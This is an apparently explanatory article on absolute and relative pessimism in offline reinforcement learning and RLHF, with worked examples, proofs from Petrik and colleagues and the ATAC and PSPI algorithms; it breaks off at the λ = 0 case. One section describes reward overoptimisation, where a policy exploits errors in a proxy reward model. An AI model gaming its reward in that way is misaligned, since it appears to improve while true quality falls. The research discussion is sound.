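# Relative and absolute pessimism in offline reinforcement learning and RLHF

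## What is pessimism in offline learning, and what are its absolute and relative forms?

Pessimism, in machine learning, is a way of choosing how to act when the learner can't collect more data. The existing data usually fit several accounts of the world, and a plan that does very well under one may do poorly under another. A pessimistic method scores each plan under the least favourable account that fits the data, and picks the plan with the best score. Absolute pessimism scores a plan by its worst-case performance. Relative pessimism scores it by its worst-case improvement over a reference plan, often the one used to collect the data. The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, and researchers now also apply it to training language models on human preferences.

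### Learning from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning deals with decisions that come in sequence. At each step an agent observes a state s (say, a patient's condition), takes an action a (a treatment), receives a numerical reward r, and moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. Add a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less, and the result is a Markov decision process. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions: π(a|s) is the probability of taking a in state s. Its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

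J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

and the aim is a policy with the highest possible J. Many methods work through a critic, a learned function that estimates the long-run value of an action in a state.

In the usual, online form of reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an alternative in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset of records (s, a, r, s′) collected by a behavior policy μ, which may be unknown. The new policy interacts with the real environment only at deployment. This is useful in medicine, driving and robotics, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous and logs of ordinary practice already exist. Because the records include rewards, an offline learner may outperform the people or programs that produced them, which pure imitation can't guarantee.

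### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adapts a language model to what people want. The policy is the language model itself, the state is a prompt x and the action is a response y. Nobody hands over a numerical reward. Instead, annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer, and the standard link between those choices and a reward r is the Bradley–Terry model:

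P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])).

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward gap of 1 raises the better option's chance to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. Developers fit a reward model r̂ that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences in reward enter the formula, so comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, which complicates absolute pessimism.

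The developers then train the policy against the fitted reward while charging it for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model they started from. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the standard objective:

maximise over π: E[ r̂(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the old one, and equals zero when they are identical. The KL coefficient β controls how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r̂/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. With β = 0.1, scoring one point higher than another response multiplies a response's relative odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000, so even small errors in r̂ can change the policy a great deal.

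When the comparisons stay fixed, RLHF is an offline problem with a single step. It differs from offline problems in medicine or robotics mainly in what the learner doesn't know. In those fields, the learner may not know how the world responds to an action. In RLHF, as Hahami and colleagues note, the transitions are deterministic (each new word is added to the text so far) and the reward is uncertain.

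### Why maximising an estimate fails

Choosing the policy with the highest estimated value can fail when the data cover some policies poorly. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) explains this with a multi-armed bandit, a problem with one state and several actions. As a numerical example, suppose 1,000 patients received an established treatment and 700 recovered, which matches its true recovery rate of 70%. Nine other treatments have a true recovery rate of 50%, and doctors tried each on only two patients. The chance that both patients recover on at least one of the nine is 1 − 0.75⁹, or about 92%. Choosing the treatment with the highest observed recovery rate therefore selects an inferior one about 92% of the time, even though there is ample data on the better one.

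Although each estimate here is unbiased, taking the maximum favours whichever estimate happens to err upwards, and errors are largest where data are thinnest. The problem is worse where there are no data at all. A blog post by Microsoft researchers describes a hypothetical agent that learns from fifty years of treatment records and recommends amputation for pneumonia. No record shows what happens to a pneumonia patient after an amputation, so nothing in the data refutes the hypothesis that it works. Unlike an online learner, an offline learner cannot correct such an error by acting on it and observing the result. In problems with many steps, the error also spreads because the critic's estimate for one state depends on its estimates for the states that follow.

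In RLHF the same failure is called reward overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it in a synthetic set-up where a "gold-standard" reward model, instead of human annotators, supplied the labels for training a proxy reward model. The policy then trained against the proxy. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward first rose, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and later fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

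The KL penalty may not solve this problem. In the reinforcement learning runs of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, adding the penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting model but brought no measurable gain in the gold score. That result comes from one 2022 set-up and may not hold for every use of the penalty. But there is reason to expect trouble elsewhere, because the KL term depends on how far the policy has moved and carries no information about where the reward model is wrong. Jiang and Xie add that the term restrains the policy only weakly, because its logarithm allows enormous ratios between new and old probabilities at a modest penalty.

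More comparison data increase the achievable gain, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies a simplified model in which responses have independent, normally distributed rewards. With n comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly like √min{log n, K}. Once K passes about log n, a larger budget allows no further gain, and extra optimisation risks exploiting errors in the proxy. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log n by only a quarter. The paper's experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, fit this curve closely.

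### Uncertainty sets, coverage and realizability

Pessimistic methods replace the single best estimate with a collection of hypotheses. A hypothesis M can be a model of the transitions, a value function or a reward function, and J_M(π) is the value that π would have if M were true. Let L(M) measure how badly M fits the data, for instance as the negative logarithm of the probability that M assigns to them. The uncertainty set, also called a version space or confidence set, contains every hypothesis that fits nearly as well as the best one:

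𝓜 = { M : L(M) ≤ L(best fit) + α }.

The number α is the radius. In the hospital example, with a radius of 2 applied to each treatment separately, two recoveries out of two are compatible with any true rate from about 37% upwards, while 700 out of 1,000 are compatible only with rates from about 67% to 73%. Ranking the treatments by the bottom of each range therefore puts the established treatment well ahead. In general, as Jiang and Xie show for the bandit, a learner that ranks by valid lower bounds loses at most the amount by which it underestimates the best action. Ranking by point estimates instead exposes the learner to the largest error on any action.

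When the hypotheses are value functions, each policy gets its own uncertainty set, because a value function belongs to a particular policy. The measure of fit is the Bellman error, which is the gap between the value of an action now and the reward plus the discounted value of what comes next.

Searching inside a hard boundary is often inconvenient, so practical algorithms use a penalty form. They look for the hypothesis that minimises

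J_M(π) + λ · L(M)

over all hypotheses, where λ is the data-fit weight. A large λ makes poor fit expensive and so acts like a small radius; at λ = 0 the data drop out entirely. For the treatment with two recoveries in two, the minimising recovery rate works out at 2λ (for λ up to ½): 20% when λ is 0.1, and 80% when λ is 0.4. The two forms are relatives rather than twins. Jiang and Xie caution that, because λ stays fixed instead of adjusting to enforce the boundary, the penalised algorithm has different statistical behaviour and needs its own analysis.

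How much pessimism hurts performance depends on coverage, meaning how well the data represent what a given policy would do. The concentrability coefficient measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of the share of time the policy spends on a pair to that pair's share of the dataset. A policy that spends 20% of its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the data has a coefficient of at least 20. If the policy visits a pair that is missing from the data, the coefficient is infinite.

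Methods that maximise a plain estimate need good coverage of every policy under consideration, which may be impossible. If each of twenty successive steps offers two choices and every sequence leads somewhere different, there are over a million deterministic paths, and any dataset leaves at least one path with a coefficient above a million. Pessimism requires only single-policy coverage. With a suitable radius, the learned policy performs at least as well as any policy the data cover, up to an error that grows with the square root of the ratio of that policy's coefficient to the number of records. If the data don't cover the optimal policy, the guarantee still holds against the best policy they do cover.

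All of this requires realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses. If the truth is in the uncertainty set, the worst case can't exceed the true value. But if recovery peaks at a moderate dose and the hypotheses are all straight lines, every member of the set is false, and even the worst of them may be too favourable. For value functions, realizability is often not enough by itself, and the theory adds stronger conditions.

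### The two objectives

With these pieces in place, the objectives fit on two lines.

Absolute pessimism: max over π of min over M ∈ 𝓜 of J_M(π)

Relative pessimism: max over π of min over M ∈ 𝓜 of [ J_M(π) − J_M(π_ref) ]

Both forms can be read as a game in which the learner proposes a policy and an imaginary adversary picks the hypothesis that makes it look worst. Under absolute pessimism, the adversary picks the hypothesis under which the policy gets the least reward. Under relative pessimism, it picks the one under which the policy falls furthest short of the reference, so it gains nothing from a hypothesis that is equally bad for both.

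The relative objective values both policies under the same M. Suppose the data are consistent with two hypotheses, that a hospital's patients are robust or that they are frail. Current practice would save 60 patients in a hundred if they are robust and 40 if they are frail, while a new policy would save 65 and 45. The new policy saves five more under either hypothesis, so its worst-case improvement is 5. If the hypotheses could differ between the two policies, the new policy's worst case of 45 would be compared with current practice's best case of 60, and the better policy would look 15 worse. Even current practice would fail this test against itself, because its worst case is 40 and its best is 60. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, made this criticism of what was then the standard check for whether a new policy is safe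 to adopt.

Their paper already contains the relative objective, under the name robust baseline regret, for uncertain transition models and a known baseline policy. The term "relative pessimism" comes from *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022), which used the idea to build a deep learning algorithm, ATAC, with the behavior policy as the reference. The ATAC paper uses β for the data-fit weight, written λ here, which is easy to confuse with the KL coefficient β in RLHF. The data-fit weight controls how far the adversary may stray from the data, while the KL coefficient controls how far the policy may stray from its starting model.

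Under pessimism, subtracting the value of a reference policy can change which policy ranks highest, because J_M(π_ref) varies with the hypothesis M and the subtraction can therefore change which hypothesis is the worst. With a single known model, J(π_ref) is a constant, so subtracting it from every score doesn't affect the ranking.

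## When do the two objectives choose different policies?

The two objectives can choose different policies even in a problem with one state, three actions and two models, and this example also shows what we lose by using each objective.

### One problem, two answers

Suppose two models, M1 and M2, fit a dataset equally well. The table lists each action's reward under each model and its score under each objective.

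| Action | Value under M1 | Value under M2 | Worst-case value | Worst-case improvement over the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| c | 6 | 2 | 2 | +1 |

The reference is like a hospital's usual drug, which works well in some populations and badly in others. Action c is like a better dose of the same drug, and b is like an unrelated drug with a modest effect in every population. The data don't determine which population the hospital serves.

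Absolute pessimism picks b because it has the highest worst-case value, 2.5. That is the best choice if M2 is true, but if M1 is true, the hospital has replaced a treatment worth 5 with one worth 2.5. Relative pessimism picks c, which beats the reference by 1 under both models but has a worst-case value of only 2.

With these numbers, c looks like the better choice. It earns 3.5 more than b under M1 and 0.5 less under M2, so it earns more on average unless M1 has a probability below one in eight. But b looks better if it earns 4.9 under both models and c earns 5.1 under M1 and 1.1 under M2. Relative pessimism still picks c, for a guaranteed gain of 0.1 over the reference, even though b would lose only 0.1 against the reference under M1 and would gain 3.9 under M2.

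In other problems, the worst-case result is what matters. If any result below 2.5 would force the hospital to close the ward, then b is the only acceptable action in the original table. A result below 2.5 would close the ward even if the usual drug would have failed too.

### What relative pessimism guarantees

The main guarantee has a short proof. A policy's worst-case improvement, G(π), is the smallest value of J_M(π) − J_M(π_ref) over the models M in the set.

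The reference ties with itself under every model, so G(π_ref) = 0. Relative pessimism chooses the policy π̂ with the highest G, and the reference was one of the candidates, so G(π̂) is at least zero. If the true model is in the uncertainty set, the true improvement can't be smaller than the smallest improvement in the set. Therefore

J(π̂) − J(π_ref) ≥ G(π̂) ≥ 0,

and the chosen policy is no worse than the reference.

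The proof assumes that the truth is in the set and that the reference is among the policies under consideration. The learner doesn't have to find the exact maximum, because the guarantee holds for any policy with a G of zero or more. It can stop early at any such policy, provided it has computed the worst case correctly. G is also a lower bound on the improvement, so c is guaranteed to beat the reference by at least 1. Petrik and colleagues define their problem in these terms, as finding the largest ζ such that some policy beats the baseline (their word for the reference) by at least ζ under every model.

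According to the Microsoft researchers, the learner has an incentive to leave the reference policy only for one that is better under every hypothesis consistent with the data. If the reference is optimal under even one of these hypotheses, no policy can beat it there, so the guaranteed gain is zero, however much a policy might gain under the others.

The two objectives can also choose different policies when the relative objective produces a tie. In an example that Petrik and colleagues construct for a different purpose, the alternative is never worse than the reference but scores no higher on the relative objective. With simple numbers filled in, the reference earns 1 under one model and 2 under the other, while the alternative earns 3 and 2. The worst-case improvement over the reference is zero for both policies, so the relative objective ranks them equally. Absolute pessimism chooses the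 alternative because its worst-case return is 2, compared with 1 for the reference. A sensible implementation could break such ties in favour of the alternative, but the relative objective doesn't require it.

### What absolute pessimism guarantees

Absolute pessimism chooses the policy π̃ with the highest floor. If the truth is in the set, then

J(π̃) ≥ min J_M(π̃) ≥ min J_M(π_ref),

where both minimums run over the models in the set. The chosen policy will do at least as well as the reference would do in the reference's worst case. That is weaker than doing as well as the reference will in fact do.

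The gap between those two guarantees depends on how uncertain the reference's own value is. Let w be the difference between that value under the most favourable model and under the least favourable one. The reference's true value is at most w above its worst-case value, so absolute pessimism can lose at most w relative to the reference. In the example, w is 4 and the loss under M1 is 2.5. No smaller bound holds in general. If the only alternative to the reference earned 1.01 under both models, absolute pessimism would choose it, and would lose 3.99 if M1 were true.

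The same number, w, limits how much worst-case value relative pessimism can give up. The worst-case improvement of π̃ over the reference is at least π̃'s worst-case value minus the reference's best-case value. Relative pessimism chooses π̂, whose worst-case improvement is at least as large. Adding the reference's worst-case value to that improvement shows that π̂'s worst-case value is at most w below the highest available. Each method's choice therefore falls short of the best score under the other's objective by at most w.

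If w is zero, the subtracted value is a constant, as it is with a single known model, so the two objectives choose the same policies. Petrik and colleagues prove this in Proposition 7 for the case where the learner knows exactly what follows each action the baseline would take. They assume throughout that rewards are known, so the baseline then has the same value in every model.

Real data only approach that condition. Petrik and colleagues measure model error by the total absolute difference between the estimated and true probabilities of the next state, which can be at most 2. In a problem with ten states and four actions, their formula allows, at 95% confidence, an error of about 0.52 after 100 observations of an action in a state, and about 0.17 after 1,000. This bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations.

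This limits how much the choice of objective can matter. When the reference is the behavior policy and data are plentiful, the reference's value should vary little across a well-sized uncertainty set. The policy chosen under either objective is then nearly optimal under the other. Larger differences are possible only if the set is wider than the data require or the data cover the reference poorly.

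### Comparing both policies under one model

A developer could try to get a safety guarantee from absolute pessimism by finding the policy with the highest worst-case value and deploying it only if that value exceeds the reference policy's best-case value, otherwise keeping the reference. A policy that passes this check beats the reference under every model, because its lowest possible value is above the reference's highest.

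But the check can also reject a policy that beats the reference everywhere, as it did with the robust and frail patients. In the three-action example, the reference's ceiling is 5, while b and c have floors of 2.5 and 2. The hospital would therefore keep its usual drug and forgo a guaranteed gain of 1.

Petrik and colleagues give a two-step example. The first step is well understood, and a better action there gives a reward 1 higher than the baseline's. The second step gives a reward of +10 or −10, depending on the model, regardless of the first action. The better policy therefore has a return of 11 or −9, and the baseline has a return of 10 or −10. The better policy gains exactly 1 under either model, but it fails the check, which compares its worst return (−9) with the baseline's best (+10).

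Absolute pessimism finds the better policy here, because a floor of −9 beats a floor of −10, but the check then rejects that policy. The two objectives would choose different policies if the second step also offered a safe action with zero reward. Absolute pessimism would then choose the better first action followed by the safe one, for a floor of 1. If the favourable model were true, this policy would return 1, while the baseline would have returned 10. Relative pessimism would still choose the policy that improves on the baseline by 1 under both models.

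With the check, the developer must also adopt either the whole new policy or the whole baseline. Relative pessimism can change the baseline in states where the data are good and keep it elsewhere. Petrik and colleagues prove the same worst-case performance bound for both methods, but show that the method with the check can do arbitrarily worse on some problems.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

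Under the relative objective, a mixture of two actions can guarantee a larger average gain over the baseline than either action alone. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, the baseline earns 2 under one model and 1 under the other. One alternative earns 3 and 1, so it gains 1 under the first model and nothing under the second. A second alternative earns 2 under both, so it gains nothing under the first model and 1 under the second. Each alternative has a guaranteed gain of zero, but choosing between them with a fair coin gains ½ on average under either model.

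The best deterministic guarantee here is zero, so no multiple of it covers this shortfall. The coin toss's guarantee holds only on average. On any one occasion the agent takes a single action, which may gain nothing.

Under absolute pessimism, the coin flip doesn't help here. The alternatives have worst-case returns of 1 and 2, so the objective selects the one that earns 2 for certain. More generally, in a one-step problem where the uncertainty about each action is separate from the rest, the worst case of a mixture is the average of the actions' worst cases, which can't exceed the best of them. The reference term removes that separation. A model that lowers an alternative's return may also lower the reference's, so the adversary has to weigh the two effects against each other.

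This coupling makes the relative objective hard to compute. Petrik and colleagues prove that the full problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time. Even finding the worst model for one fixed policy is NP-hard, because a single model must lower the candidate's return and raise the baseline's across all the states they share. By contrast, efficient algorithms exist for the absolute objective when the error limit applies to each state and action separately.

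Their workaround treats the baseline's transitions as known exactly. The problem then becomes an ordinary worst-case problem (Proposition 7). In the two-step example, the workaround still finds the better policy because both policies face the same uncertain second step. But the true model may lie outside the smaller set of models that this assumption leaves, and then the improvement proof no longer applies.

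### How far from the best policy?

Being no worse than the reference is a modest achievement if the reference is poor. Theorem 5 of Petrik and colleagues limits the distance from the best policy in the true model, π*. The proof starts from the fact that π̂ improves on the reference by at least G(π̂), and that G(π̂) is at least as large as G(π*). It follows that

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [ J(π*) − J(π_ref) ] − G(π*).

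The next step replaces G(π*) with something smaller, the worst case of π* minus the best case of the reference. After rearranging, the loss is at most

[ J(π*) − min J_M(π*) ] + [ max J_M(π_ref) − J(π_ref) ].

This adds the amount by which the set may underestimate the best policy to the amount by which it may overestimate the reference. Petrik and colleagues then convert both terms into model error. Let R be the largest possible reward in absolute terms, and let ē(π) be the average model error over the states and actions that π visits. The final bound is

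J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ min { 2γR/(1−γ)² · [ ē(π*) + ē(π_ref) ], J(π*) − J(π_ref) }.

This bound is useful because it depends on average errors. If the learner simply optimised the estimated model, the bound would depend on the largest error anywhere, including in states that neither π* nor the reference ever visits.

The first term of the bound can be uninformative even with a lot of data. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, every policy's value lies between −10 and 10, so no loss can exceed 20. The multiplier is 180, and in the ten-state problem above, with 1,000 observations of every action in every state, the first term is about 59. It falls below 20 only after roughly 9,000 observations of every action in every state. Until then, the theorem guarantees only its second term, which restates that the new policy is no worse than the reference.

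Absolute pessimism has the simpler guarantee against the best policy, π*. The policy it chooses earns at least the worst-case return of π*, so its loss compared with π* is at most J(π*) − min J_M(π*). The relative bound has an extra term for the reference policy, which brings no benefit when the only goal is to approach the optimum and there is no existing practice to protect.

That comparison is a little unfair to relative pessimism, because splitting G(π*) into two separate extremes discards the shared uncertainty that the relative objective exploits. In the three-action example, if M1 is true, c is the best action. The split bound on relative pessimism's loss is then 4, while the unsplit bound is (6 − 5) − 1 = 0. The actual loss is 0, since relative pessimism picks c.

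### Maximin and minimax regret

Decision theorists faced a similar choice well before offline learning existed. In 1939, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed that someone who declines to put probabilities on the possible states of the world should minimise the largest expected loss (Giocoli, 2011, *From Wald to Savage*). When outcomes are measured in income, this rule is maximin, which selects the act with the highest worst-case income. Absolute pessimism is the same rule, with the uncertainty set in place of the states.

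Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, thought that this version was untenable and that the rule should apply to a different quantity. For each state of the world, this quantity is the income from the best act in that state minus the income from the act under consideration. Savage called it loss. Most people now call it regret, and minimax regret is the rule that minimizes the largest regret. Savage adds that the two rules agree in the problems Wald considered typical. They must agree whenever the best attainable income is the same in every state, for the same reason as in Proposition 7.

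Savage's argument against maximin involves a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new one costs 1 unit whether or not the old one is sound. Using the old ladder brings a benefit of 1 if it's sound and an injury worth −10 if it's defective. The maximin choice is to buy. Suppose the owner can test the old ladder first. If it's defective, no plan can do better than −1, and any plan that might lead to using it risks doing worse. So under maximin the owner buys a new ladder however strong the evidence that the old one is sound, which Savage found absurd.

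Minimax regret handles this case better. Suppose a test is right 99% of the time and the plan is to use the ladder if it passes. The plan's expected regret is 0.09 if the ladder is defective and 0.02 if it's sound, whereas always buying has a regret of 2 if the ladder is sound. Minimax regret therefore favours a plan that uses the test result. It may not always do so, however. *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015) reports a 1992 argument by Parmigiani that minimax regret has the same flaw.

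Relative pessimism does no better than maximin with the ladder. If the reference is to buy a new ladder, the test-based plan is 0.09 worse when the old one is defective, so the owner sticks with buying. If the reference is to use the old ladder, the plan is 0.02 worse when it is sound, so the owner sticks with using it. Each reference is optimal in one of the two states, which rules out any guaranteed gain, as shown above. Offline learners partly escape the objection because their data help to decide which hypotheses belong in the uncertainty set, so enough successful tests would remove "defective" from it.

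Researchers later applied minimax regret to sequential problems. Xu and Mannor's *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* (2009) defined regret as how much worse a strategy chosen in advance performs than the best strategy someone could choose after learning the unknown reward parameters, and proved that minimising the worst-case regret is NP-hard. *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2013) noted that most robust methods had focused on maximin and that regret was a more recent alternative. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) applies the same definition of regret to a finite set of possible models.

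For a single known model, a policy's regret relative to the best policy is the expected sum of one-step gaps, as *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) proves. Each gap is how much worse it is to take the policy's action at that step and act optimally afterwards than to act optimally from that step on. The difficulty is in choosing one policy for many models, each with its own optimal policy.

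Petrik and colleagues also speak of minimising regret, but they measure it against a baseline policy that stays the same under every model. Xu and Mannor measure it against the best policy for each model, so their regret is never negative. Regret to a baseline is negative when the chosen policy improves on the baseline.

In the three-action example, minimising regret to the best action and minimising regret to the reference both choose c. The largest regret to the best action is 0.5 for c, 1.5 for the reference and 3.5 for b. Adding an action d that earns 12 under M1 and nothing under M2 changes this. The other actions now miss out on the 12 under M1, so their largest regrets rise to 6 for c, 7 for the reference and 9.5 for b, while d's is 2.5. Minimax regret therefore switches to d, which earns 1 less than the reference if M2 is true. Allowing mixtures reduces this shortfall, but the best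 mixture of c and d still earns less than the reference under M2. Absolute pessimism stays with b, and relative pessimism stays with c. So minimising regret to the best policy doesn't guarantee matching existing practice, and a result about one kind of regret doesn't automatically carry over to the other.

Savage raised a further objection that applies to all of these rules. He considered a version of minimax for groups, in which each member holds a different opinion about the world and the group picks the act that minimizes the largest loss as judged by any member. He called it "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion has the same influence however many people hold it. An uncertainty set with a hard boundary weights hypotheses in much the same way. A model that barely fits the data well enough to be included can decide the outcome as easily as the one that fits best, while a model just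 outside the boundary has no influence. The penalty form avoids this sharp cut-off.

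## How does the adversarially trained actor-critic work?

ATAC trains an actor, which is the policy π, against a critic f(s, a). Training pushes the critic towards estimates that fit the data but make the actor look worse than the behavior policy μ, and pushes the actor towards actions that score well under those estimates. The algorithm adapts a method based on absolute pessimism from the previous year, and the central change is to one term in the critic's objective.

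### Bellman-consistent pessimism and PSPI

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built their uncertainty sets out of value functions. Let Q^π(s, a) be the true value of taking a in s and following π afterwards, and let f(s, π) be the average of f(s, a) over the actions that π would take in s. In this notation the Bellman error of f, which is zero when f is Q^π, is

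f(s, a) − R(s, a) − γ·E[ f(s′, π) ].

If f assigns an action a value of 10, the reward is 1, the next state has a value of 8 and γ is 0.9, then the Bellman error is 10 − 1 − 0.9 × 8 = 1.8. 𝓔(π, f) denotes the average squared Bellman error over the states and actions in the data.

Estimating 𝓔 is harder than it looks, because each record contains only one next state. Suppose an action has no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10 with equal probability, and ignore discounting. The correct value is 5, yet every record shows a gap of 5 and a squared error of 25. Xie and colleagues remove this noise by subtracting the smallest squared error that any function g in the critic class 𝓕 achieves against the same targets:

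𝓔(π, f) ≈ avg[ (f(s, a) − r − γf(s′, π))² ] − min over g of avg[ (g(s, a) − r − γf(s′, π))² ].

In the example, both terms are 25, so the estimate is correctly 0. The subtraction works only if 𝓕 contains a function close to the average target. This condition is called completeness, and it goes beyond realizability.

The uncertainty set for π then contains every f whose estimated error is below the radius, and the method chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value f(s₀, π) at the start state s₀. Many earlier methods instead lowered the value of every state and action separately, which can be far too cautious. Suppose a policy reaches two states equally often, and the data show that one is worth 10 and the other 0, but not which is which. The policy is worth 5 under every hypothesis consistent with the data, but bounding each state separately gives both states, and therefore the policy,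 a value of 0.

Nobody can search over all policies this way, so Xie and colleagues also proposed an iterative version, Pessimistic Soft Policy Iteration (PSPI). Each round has two steps:

1. The critic f_t minimises f(s₀, π_t) + λ·𝓔(π_t, f).
2. The actor multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η·f_t(s, a)), where η is a step size, and rescales the results to sum to one.

With η = 0.1 and two actions with critic values of 6 and 4, the update raises the odds of the higher-valued action by about 22%. Xie and colleagues proved guarantees for PSPI but left benchmark tests to later work.

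### From the start state to the dataset

A relative version needs J(π) − J(μ) in a form that the learner can compute from records. The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, provides it:

J(π) − J(μ) = 1/(1 − γ) · E_μ[ Q^π(s, π) − Q^π(s, a) ].

Here E_μ averages over the states and actions that μ produces, with later steps discounted. The proof expands Q^π(s, a), the value of a recorded action, into its reward plus the average of γQ^π(s′, π). The bracket therefore averages to Q^π(s, π) − γQ^π(s′, π), minus the reward. Along a trajectory, each step's γQ^π(s′, π) cancels against the next step's discounted Q^π(s, π), leaving only the starting value, which contributes (1 − γ)J(π). The subtracted reward averages to (1 − γ)J(μ) under μ.

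This can be checked in an example with one state, two actions that give rewards of 1 and 0, and γ = 0.9. A policy π that always takes the better action has J(π) = 10, and a policy μ that chooses each action with probability 1/2 has J(μ) = 5. If π is followed afterwards, the better action has value 10 and the other has value 9. The actions μ chooses therefore have an average value of 9.5, which is 0.5 less than the value of π's action. Dividing 0.5 by 1 − γ = 0.1 gives 5, which equals J(π) − J(μ).

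The lemma is convenient for offline learning because it combines μ's states with π's values. The learner has records of μ's states and none of π's. Replacing the unknown Q^π with a critic f gives the quantity at the centre of ATAC:

𝓛(π, f) = E_μ[ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ].

For each record, the learner computes the critic's value for the action the current policy would take in state s, then subtracts the critic's value for the recorded action. It does not need to know μ's probabilities.

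This also fits the definition of relative pessimism, which evaluates both policies under the same hypothesis. Any f and π define an imaginary reward, f(s, a) − γ·E[f(s′, π)], under which f is exactly the value function of π. So every critic amounts to a hypothesis about the reward, and 𝓛(π, f) is (1 − γ) times the improvement of π over μ under that hypothesis. The Bellman error is the imaginary reward minus the real one. PSPI's term, f(s₀, π), is the value of π under the same imaginary reward, without μ's value subtracted.

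### The game

Cheng and colleagues set ATAC up as a Stackelberg game, an idea from economics in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds to it. The actor leads and the critic follows:

π̂ maximises 𝓛(π, f^π) over policies π in the class Π,

where f^π minimises 𝓛(π, f) + λ·𝓔(π, f) over critics f in the class 𝓕.

Only the critic pays the penalty weighted by λ. The actor's score is 𝓛 alone.

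Cheng and colleagues motivate the comparison with μ using a commuter who can walk, which takes 30 minutes, or catch a bus, which takes 5 minutes if it is on time and 30 if it is late. The two options are equal under absolute pessimism because each takes 30 minutes in the worst case. If the commuter has been choosing by coin toss, always walking would take 12.5 minutes longer on average when the bus is on time, while always taking the bus would never be slower on average. Continuing to toss the coin also has a worst-case change of zero, so relative pessimism rules out walking but doesn't require taking the bus.

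An example with numbers for the critic shows the penalty at work. A clinic sees one kind of patient. Treatment A has reward 0, treatment B has reward 1, and μ gives B to 20% of patients. The critic consists of two numbers between 0 and 1, f(A) and f(B). If a new policy gives B to an extra share x of patients, then

𝓛 = x·[ f(B) − f(A) ] and 𝓔 = 0.8·f(A)² + 0.2·(f(B) − 1)².

For positive x, the critic reduces 𝓛 by lowering f(B) and raising f(A) until the penalty for fitting the data worse outweighs the gain. This happens at f(B) = 1 − x/(0.4λ) and f(A) = x/(1.6λ). The actor's score is then x − 3.125x²/λ, which is highest at x = 0.16λ. With λ = 1, the clinic should give B to 36% of patients, and with λ = 5 or more, it should give B to everyone.

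The unlimited data in this example leave no doubt that B is better, yet the policy at λ = 1 shifts only partway toward B. A hard boundary with a small radius would have excluded the critic's exaggerations, whereas the penalty only discourages them.

### Proposition 3, line by line

Cheng and colleagues' Proposition 3 states that the game's solution is no worse than μ for any λ ≥ 0. It assumes unlimited data, so that averages are exact. For any policy π in Π,

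(1 − γ)·[ J(π) − J(μ) ]

= 𝓛(π, Q^π)

= 𝓛(π, Q^π) + λ·𝓔(π, Q^π)

≥ 𝓛(π, f^π) + λ·𝓔(π, f^π)

≥ 𝓛(π, f^π).

The first equality is the performance difference lemma. The second holds because the true value function has no Bellman error, so the added term is zero. The first inequality uses realizability. The critic f^π minimises the expression over 𝓕, so if Q^π is in 𝓕, the minimum can't be higher than the value at Q^π. The last inequality drops a term that can't be negative.

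So the actor's score is at most 1 − γ times its true improvement over μ. The policy π̂ has the highest score in Π, and the proof assumes that Π contains μ, so π̂ scores at least as high as μ. The score of μ is zero for any critic f, because 𝓛(μ, f) compares μ's actions with themselves. The score of π̂ is therefore at least zero, which implies that J(π̂) ≥ J(μ).

The assumption that Π contains μ can fail on ordinary data. Suppose half the drivers in a dataset pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, while every policy in Π draws steering angles from a single bell curve. No policy in Π can reproduce the data, and the one centered on the average angle steers into the obstacle.

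The proof requires only that λ be nonnegative. The general improvement proof for a hard-edged set needed a radius large enough for the set to contain Q^π. In the penalty form, Q^π is always available to the critic and has zero penalty, which turns safe policy improvement into robust policy improvement. The proof also doesn't need completeness.

The same steps give absolute pessimism a valid lower bound on J(π), but at π = μ this bound may lie well below J(μ), by an amount that depends on λ. Maximizing the bound can then select a policy with a higher bound than μ but a lower true value.

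### What happens at λ = 0

At λ = 0 the critic pays nothing for contradicting the data, and rewards and next states disappear from the game:

maximise over π, minimise over f: E_μ[ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ].

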